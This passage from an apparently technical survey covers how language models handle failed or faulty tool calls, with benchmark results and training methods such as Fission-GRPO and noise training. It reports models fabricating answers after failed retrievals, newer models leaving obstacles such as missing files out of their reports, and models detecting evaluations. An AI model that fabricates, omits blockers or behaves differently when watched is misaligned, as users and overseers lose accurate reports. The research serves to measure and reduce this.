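Adding the status line changed 92 of the 688 responses from dishonest to honest and one from honest to dishonest. Sethi and colleagues argue that it works because it gives the model something to write in place of an answer. This fits the two-step idea, because the model can evidently recognise most of these failures when it has to report whether the retrieval worked. But their instruction also lists what counts as a failure, including nulls, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. These are the benchmark's own failure types, so the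 list may account for part of the improvement.

Adding the same instruction to the framework prompts helped less. On eight systems the researchers had held back from development, CrewAI's rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%. On the full set, LlamaIndex's rate fell from 13.4% to 3.6% and smolagents' from 12.1% to 5.8%.

The status line also lets a program check the response. The rest of the response was honest more than 99.6% of the time when the model wrote FAILED, but the model fabricated in nearly half of cases when it left the line out. Every tool call in the benchmark fails, so before adopting the instruction, a developer would want to measure how often it makes a model write FAILED after a successful call.

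### Doubting a correct result

Some reasoning models make the opposite mistake and recalculate a correct result in text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) saw this when they gave DeepSeek-R1 a Python interpreter, and they call it "code result distrust" in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*. R1 had learned to solve problems in long stretches of text with frequent self-checks, and it kept checking the arithmetic after Python had done it. It also tended to start long calculations in words before turning to code.

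To discourage both habits, the researchers inserted hints into R1's reasoning. When R1 began to recheck Python's output, the hint was "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations". When it began a long manual calculation, the hint suggested using code. In one competition problem, the two hints together saved about 5,000 tokens. Language models placed the hints too imprecisely, so the researchers inserted them by hand in solutions to 30 problems. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on these solutions, had it attempt 820 more problems, and discarded every attempt that was wrong or showed either habit. They then trained the original model on the remaining attempts and the hand-edited solutions.

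The final model averaged 81.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 77.5% for the original model and 81.8% for a version trained on 800 solutions with only a general hint to use code. The main benefit of the targeted hints was efficiency. On the 2024 AIME, the final model used 40 to 50% fewer tokens than the general-hint version, at similar accuracy. It is unclear how much of this reduction came from less distrust, because the training also discouraged slow manual calculation.

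Li and colleagues also counted how often the models' scripts checked something the model had already worked out in words. With the general hint, most scripts did this (68.2% in one passage of the paper and 82.4% in another). With the targeted hints, about half did. These counts don't measure distrust of the tool, which would involve the model using its reasoning in words to check the code.

A model is sometimes right to doubt a tool's output. In the inscribed-circle problem described earlier, rechecking the geometry behind the script might have corrected the answer, though rechecking the arithmetic would not have. Li and colleagues therefore want the model to check the logic of its code but discourage it from rechecking Python's arithmetic.

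### Letting the output replace the reasoning

A correct output can also lead a model to stop reasoning too soon. Suppose the question is whether $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every integer $n \ge 0$. A script that tests $n=0$ to $39$ correctly reports a prime every time, but a model that takes this as proof would be wrong, since $n=40$ gives $1681 = 41^2$.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this habit "tool-induced myopia". They collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them with and without a code interpreter. For problems with correct final answers, GPT-5 compared the two solutions and chose the one with fewer reasoning errors.

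| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Judge preferred the solution without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.4 |

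On average, using code improved the answers but made the reasoning slightly worse. Arithmetic errors became rarer, while unjustified steps and unsupported assumptions became more common. Solutions with code also omitted more of the reference solution's steps (48.8% against 46.2%), although a valid solution that took a different route would also score worse on this measure.

The decline in reasoning quality isn't uniform. The judge preferred the solutions with code for only two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which also gained the most accuracy from code. But a separate model that scores individual steps gave the opposite result for Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning score fell from 77.9% to 57.8%. Because these measures conflict, the average decline is less certain than the gain in accuracy.

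The reasoning usually looked worse in solutions with more tool calls, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues take as a sign that heavier reliance on the tool makes the problem worse. But a model probably makes more calls on problems that it finds hard or that suit trial and error, and its reasoning might be weaker on those anyway. The researchers also read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found the habit in 54.3% of them, which confirms that it exists but is weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary solutions.

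Two remedies were tested on GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions to the ordinary ones with code in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second was preference training on pairs of solutions with the same results, which taught the model to favour the solution with full reasoning over the one that relied on the tool. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions in 58.2% of comparisons, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%.

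This advice and the hint that Python's calculations need no doubting can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A model can usually rely on a script to compute what it was told to compute, but it still has to check whether that computation answers the problem. The same check would catch a null or outdated balance.

### Obstacles that models leave out of their reports

Most of these tests used models that are no longer the newest, and much of the evidence on current models comes from their developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI gave its coding agent, Codex, added instructions that substantially reduce these omissions.

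This complicates the finding that models report explicit errors honestly. A missing file usually produces an explicit error, but Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value, so the model had little else to report. At the end of a long coding task, a model may have dozens of things to report, and it can leave out the missing file without writing a false sentence. The improvement in Codex fits Sethi and colleagues' result with the status line, since in both cases instructions made the model more likely to disclose a failure.

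OpenAI now tests for this kind of behaviour regularly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test called "Broken Search Tool" among its checks for deceptive interactions with users. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists that test and another called "Blocker Deception", which also has its own section in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Such tests may be getting harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that the new Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. A model that detects that a planted fault is a test may report it more carefully than a real one, and omissions would then be more common in ordinary use than in the tests.

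## Training models to recover from failed tool calls

GRPO lowers the probability of a failed tool call but doesn't teach the model what to write after one. Filtering out derailed attempts doesn't teach this either, and if the model repairs a failed call but still reaches a wrong answer, GRPO penalizes the repair too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, measured how often models succeed at a task after at least one failed call. On the multi-turn part of the function-calling benchmark BFCL, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded more than half the time and Qwen3-8B only about 20% of the time. Recovery also varies among stronger models. On OSWorld, a set of desktop-computer tasks, *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors without help and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

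### Practising from the point of failure

Fission-GRPO, from January 2026, keeps the failed call and has the model practise from there:

1. Sample eight attempts at the next tool call for each query, score them, and apply an ordinary GRPO update.
2. Pick out the attempts whose call is malformed or differs from the reference call.
3. Write an error message for each one. Fixed rules do this for malformed calls, and a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, the error simulator, does it for the rest.
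4. Join the conversation, the failed call and the message into a new prompt, and add it to a stack.
5. When the stack is large enough, take the newest prompts, sample a group of continuations from each, and update the policy on those.

Taking the newest prompts first keeps the errors close to those the current policy makes. In the last step, the failed call is part of the prompt, so training rewards or penalizes only the repair.

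The extra groups also help when every ordinary attempt at a query fails. The error message should make success more likely, so a group of continuations more often contains the mix of results that GRPO needs. (The reward gives partial credit, for example for the right tool with wrong arguments, so ordinary groups are less often useless than they would be with a right-or-wrong reward.)

Zhang and colleagues trained on 630 examples and tested on BFCL. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the "generic message" version, the model gets the same text after every error, a request to check its format, function name and parameters.

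| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Fission-GRPO, generic message | Fission-GRPO, simulated message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.80 | 17.12 | 17.75 | 20.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.37 | 36.38 | 37.25 | 40.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.75 | 42.75 | 44.00 | 46.75 |

With Fission-GRPO, the largest model's recovery rate was an average of 5.7 points higher than with GRPO, and its rate of success without any error was 1.75 points higher. GRPO scored 41.75% when given as many updates as Fission-GRPO, so more training doesn't explain the gain. Scores in each of the benchmark's four categories move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 tasks per category. A 4-point gap for one model could therefore still be partly luck, but the gain at all three model sizes is more convincing.

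Most of the improvement depends on the content of the message, which the simulator writes after reading the correct call. Zhang and colleagues told the simulator not to reveal the answer, and two annotators judged that 96% of 100 sampled messages didn't. But their example of an acceptable message is "parameter status expects value OPEN", which gives the model the value it needs. Some real interfaces return errors like that, but many don't.

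The simulator also reports an error for calls that a real tool might have run without an error. The model therefore practises responding to reported errors rather than noticing a bad result returned with the status "ok", which was the harder case in the tests of faulty outputs.

The skill carries over to the real error messages that the benchmarks return. In the retail tasks of TAU-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.3% after Fission-GRPO and 39.1% after GRPO. However, on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO scored 2 to 3 points higher than Fission-GRPO.

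One BFCL task illustrates recovery over several turns. The user asks the model to move `log.txt` into a folder called `archive`, and later to search the file for a keyword. The model enters the working directory, fails to create `archive` because the folder already exists, and then successfully moves the file.

- The untrained Qwen3-8B reacts to the error by trying to enter the working directory again. It is already inside, so this fails too, and the model falls into a loop of invalid commands.
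- The GRPO model gets past this point but then searches for `log.txt` in the directory the file has left. It guesses a path, which also fails, and then invents a parameter that the listing command doesn't have.
- The Fission-GRPO model meets the same "No such file" error, runs `find` to locate the file, enters `archive` and completes the search.

This is a single selected case, but the model recovered the way a user would want, by checking the state of the system before trying again.

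*ReGRPO* (2026) puts first-time successes and repaired attempts in the same group, whereas Fission-GRPO trains on them separately. It also penalizes the reflection between a failed call and its repair, which creates an incentive to get the call right the first time.

### Testing a repair by running it

Fission-GRPO needs a reference call to judge the repairs. Without one, a trainer could ask a stronger model for a repair, but its suggestion may be wrong. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each suggestion before training on it.

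Their policy is a 4-billion-parameter language model that directs a simulated robot through commands such as `take(name)`. Failures in this setting are ambiguous. A cup may still be on the table because the model named the wrong cup, or because the gripper slipped.

After a failure, a 20-billion-parameter coach, which has the full task rules, picks out the decision it suspects. It proposes a replacement for that decision, an action to recover from it, or both. The software restores the simulator to the earlier state, executes the proposal and lets the small model carry on. Random faults are the same in every branch, so a repair can't win by being luckier. Each action $a$ in state $s$ gets the score

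$$\mathrm{Succ}(s,a) = \frac{\text{continuations that complete the current stage}}{\text{continuations run}}$$

and the model trains on the best action in each state, provided its score is above zero. Suppose a grasp has failed and the model's own next command, to put the cup down, succeeds in 0 of 4 continuations. Moving closer succeeds in 1 of 4 and grasping again in 3 of 4. "Grasp again" becomes the training example, whether the coach or the policy proposed it.

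On 60 held-out tasks with injected faults, the trained model recovered 26.25% of the time. Training on the coach's suggestions without running them gave 5.00%, and training without a coach gave 1.66%. Only 54.5% of the suggestions passed the check, so the unchecked data presumably contained many useless repairs. It probably also covered fewer situations, because 1,536 of the 3,769 final examples come from states the policy reached by following a coach's suggestion. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the value of checking. Collecting the training data without injected faults also lowered recovery, to 14.17%.

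On a physical robot, the model succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 12 and 11 for two alternatives, but there were too few trials to rank the three.

Re-execution should be easier with a code interpreter than with a robot. If every script starts fresh, restoring the context is enough to restore the state, but a terminal session also needs a snapshot of its files. *ReTerm* (2026) takes such snapshots of failed command-line attempts and has a stronger teacher finish the task. The teacher is told only that the attempt failed, not which hidden test it failed, so it has to find the fault from the history, as the student would. The student then trains on the teacher's text from the recoveries that pass a quality filter. A possible weakness is that the teacher completes these recoveries instead of the student. Bernat and colleagues have the small model finish, so a repair that only a stronger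 model could use gets a low score.

### Disturbing the tools during training

These methods rely on the model failing on its own, but a trainer can also introduce tool faults deliberately. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) disturb tool replies in four ways: the call fails, the output is cut short, the content is wrong or inconsistent, or unnecessary detail surrounds the content. They also make some simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded.

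At most half of the 64 attempts at each task contain disturbances, and the trainer computes advantages separately for clean and disturbed attempts. For example, if 24 of 32 clean attempts and 8 of 32 disturbed attempts succeed, computing advantages over all 64 together would give every success 1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, a disturbed attempt gets 1.73 if it succeeds and −0.58 if it fails, so training penalizes the model less for failing when the tools were bad. The disturbances become more frequent and more severe once the gap in success rate between clean and disturbed attempts falls below 5 percentage points.

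The table shows the published success rates, in percent, averaged over six kinds of customer-service task. The baseline is GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one importance ratio per response. The new method also builds on GSPO.

| Model | Clean, GSPO | Clean, trained with noise | Noisy, GSPO | Noisy, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6 | 29.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.9 | 37.7 | 27.5 | 32.1 |

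Training with noise raised scores by 4 to 5 points with disturbed tools and by 1 to 2 points with clean tools. An ablation on food-delivery tasks suggests that the share of training attempts containing noise matters a great deal. When every attempt contained noise, the smaller model scored 14.75% with clean tools, compared with 13.75% for the untrained model and 22.25% for the full method.

The results don't show whether the model can handle new kinds of disturbance. The noisy test, *AgentNoiseBench*, used tasks that were new to the model, but its tool faults fall into the same four categories as the training noise. Several researchers worked on both projects.

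Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, did hold a category back. Their benchmark has 22 disturbances in four groups:

- typing errors and paraphrases in the request or the tool descriptions (4)
- duplicate or lookalike tools (6)
- misleading tool names, costs or response times (6)
- runtime errors such as a timeout, a rate limit or malformed output (6)

They retrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the existing ToolRL recipe but replaced its clean examples with examples disturbed in the first three ways. The training examples contained no runtime errors. In the runtime test, the first tool call returns an error and the model gets one more turn. The accuracies below, in percent, are calculated from the published clean scores and drops.

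| Training | Clean tools | After a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, clean data | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean data | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, disturbed data | 64.3 | 41.2 |

Training on disturbed data reduced the score drop after a runtime error from 31.5 points to 23.1, about 27%, and left the clean score essentially unchanged. But the untrained model dropped only 23.7 points, so much of the improvement seems to come from removing a weakness that training on clean data had introduced. Supervised fine-tuning introduced a far worse weakness.

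The kind of recovery is also limited. Of 1,194 tests with a runtime error, the model trained on clean data gave up without a second call in 380, and the model trained on disturbed data did so in about 240. Wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462. Zhou and colleagues fairly describe this as a more persistent retry policy, but the scoring favours persistence: repeating the correct call earns full credit even after an error about invalid credentials, when the same call would normally fail again. The test also allows only one recovery turn, so it can't show whether the model would get stuck in a loop of retries.

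Transfer was also partial in a second held-out test. After training on the first two groups of disturbances, accuracy on misleading tool names and costs rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including misleading names and costs in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%.

### Recovery@k

None of these benchmarks involves a chain of failed scripts in a mathematical solution. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, define a measure for this:

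$$\text{Recovery@}k = \frac{\text{trajectories whose first } k \text{ code blocks all fail and whose answer is right}}{\text{trajectories whose first } k \text{ code blocks all fail}}$$

A code block fails if the interpreter raises an error. Suppose the first block fails in 20 of 100 trajectories, and 12 of those 20 reach the right answer. Recovery@1 is 12/20, or 60%, because it excludes the 80 trajectories whose first block ran without an error. If the second block also fails in 5 of the 20, and 2 of those 5 reach the right answer, Recovery@2 is 2/5, or 40%.

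Hwang and colleagues used the measure to test THINC, a model that writes a short plan in prose and then only code blocks until it answers. Any reasoning after the plan goes into the code and its comments. They compared THINC with models that alternate between prose and code, using five sets of competition problems.

| Model | Format | Recovery@1 | Recovery@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINC-4B | Plan, then code | 64–69% | 33.3% |
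| THINC-4B before reinforcement learning | Plan, then code | 42.9% | 19.1% |
| ASTER-4B | Prose and code | 52.1% | 18.5% |
| rStar2-Agent-14B | Prose and code | 39.1% | 0% |

THINC-4B scored between 64% and 69% after one, two or three failures, then fell to 54.5% after four. ReTool and two other mixed models declined steadily, much as ASTER did. ASTER is the fairest comparison because it has the same base model and a similar training pipeline. Its average accuracy on the five sets is 73.8%, about 4 points below THINC's, but its Recovery@1 is at least 12 points lower. For rStar2-Agent, which averages 61.5%, more of the recovery gap may reflect weaker mathematical ability.

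The right-hand end of the curves may be unreliable because five failures in a row should be rare for a trained model. A figure like 54.5% could come from 6 trajectories out of 11. The models also fail on different problems, so each curve is based on a different set of problems.

Still, the flat stretch counts against any simple version of the drift hypothesis, in which each traceback should make the next turn worse. The stretch may be flat because THINC writes no prose after a traceback, so there is less model-written text that could contain errors before the next script. Hwang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

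The researchers filtered failed code out of the fine-tuning examples. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer then added more than 20 points to recovery after one, two or three failures. So a model can learn to recover without demonstrations of recovery or a special method, provided that its reinforcement learning includes failures.

### Less harm or better correction

A study of a different tool reached a less encouraging conclusion. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two vision-language models that can crop and enlarge part of an image. At regular checkpoints they tested the same model with and without the tool, and split the difference in accuracy into four parts:

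$$G = (\text{gain}_{\text{call}} + \text{gain}_{\text{no call}}) - (\text{harm}_{\text{call}} + \text{harm}_{\text{no call}})$$

A gain is a question that the model gets wrong without the tool and right when the tool is available. A harm is the reverse. Either can occur even if the model never calls the tool, because the tool's description in the prompt can change the answer. If a model has 10 gains and 6 harms in 100 questions, the tool raises accuracy by 4 percentage points. If training changes this to 6 gains and 1 harm, the tool raises accuracy by 5 points, even though there are fewer gains.

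The harms from tool use fell throughout training in both models, while the gains levelled off in one and declined in the other. Changes in the tool's effect accounted for only 30% and 22% of the total change in performance, and the rest was improvement that also appeared without the tool. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to coexist with the tool rather than master it.

Some of the decline in gains comes from how they are measured. As a model improves without the tool, fewer questions remain that the tool could help with, and those are the hardest. The success rate after a call rose substantially on questions the models had missed at the start, but barely improved on those they still missed without the tool at the end. Ma and colleagues checked a sample of these persistent errors by hand. In 82 of 100 cases without a call, the model should have used the tool, and in 52 of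 99 cases with a call, it had cropped the wrong region.

"Failure" in that study means a wrong answer without the tool, not a failed call, so the finding doesn't directly concern recovery from a traceback. Code may also bring larger gains than cropping, because an interpreter can do calculations that the model can't do reliably, whereas a crop shows the model part of an image it already has. This fits the ReTool experiments described earlier, in which the model trained with an interpreter did far better than the text-only version, although those were two separately trained models.

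The best evidence on code comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which inserted a wrong step into multi-turn programming tasks and had Qwen3-4B continue from the same failed state with and without GRPO training. The trained model solved 38.5% of the tasks and the untrained one 22.9%. The trained model also wrote the better next step in 67.3% of these failed states, but in only 46.8% of ordinary states. During training, the reward for whole attempts rose while the average quality of single steps fell slightly. In this setting, reinforcement learning improved correction more than the first try, which is nearly the opposite of the crop-and-zoom result.

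An experiment with a Python interpreter seems to contradict this. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, trained Qwen3-8B in the ReTool environment with a reward for the final answer. Overall accuracy rose from 51.3% to 55.1%, but accuracy in trajectories with at least one execution error fell from 49.3% to 26.2%. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy in trajectories with errors hardly changed, going from 23.7% to 22.7%.

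However, these figures compare different sets of trajectories. If the trained model solves the easier problems without an error, the trajectories with errors will come mostly from hard problems, and their success rate can fall even if the model has become better at repairs. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by giving both models the same errors, so their result is stronger evidence about recovery. Repeating their test with failed scripts in the ReTool environment would show whether the results really conflict.

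Wang and colleagues take the result as a reason to prevent errors rather than repair them. Their method adds a second advantage, based on the share of a trajectory's tool calls that run without an error:

$$\hat{A} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{A}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\hat{A}_{\text{valid calls}}$$

With this, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 58.4% overall and 53.6% in trajectories with errors. Errors occurred in 28.5% of trajectories, compared with 38.4% under the answer reward alone. Preventing errors has another advantage over repairing them, because a repaired error stays in the context. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, Wang and colleagues inserted failed actions into the history without changing the state of the house or the number of actions left. This lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than inserting neutral turns of the same length.

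Repairs also use up turns. Zhu and colleagues found that trained models' advantage shrank under a tight turn limit, and on some tasks the untrained model did better. A model that has learned to rely on a second attempt may therefore do worse than expected in a product that allows only two or three tool calls. Their remedy, BudgetMix RL, varies the turn limit during training, and they report that it improved results under both tight and generous limits.
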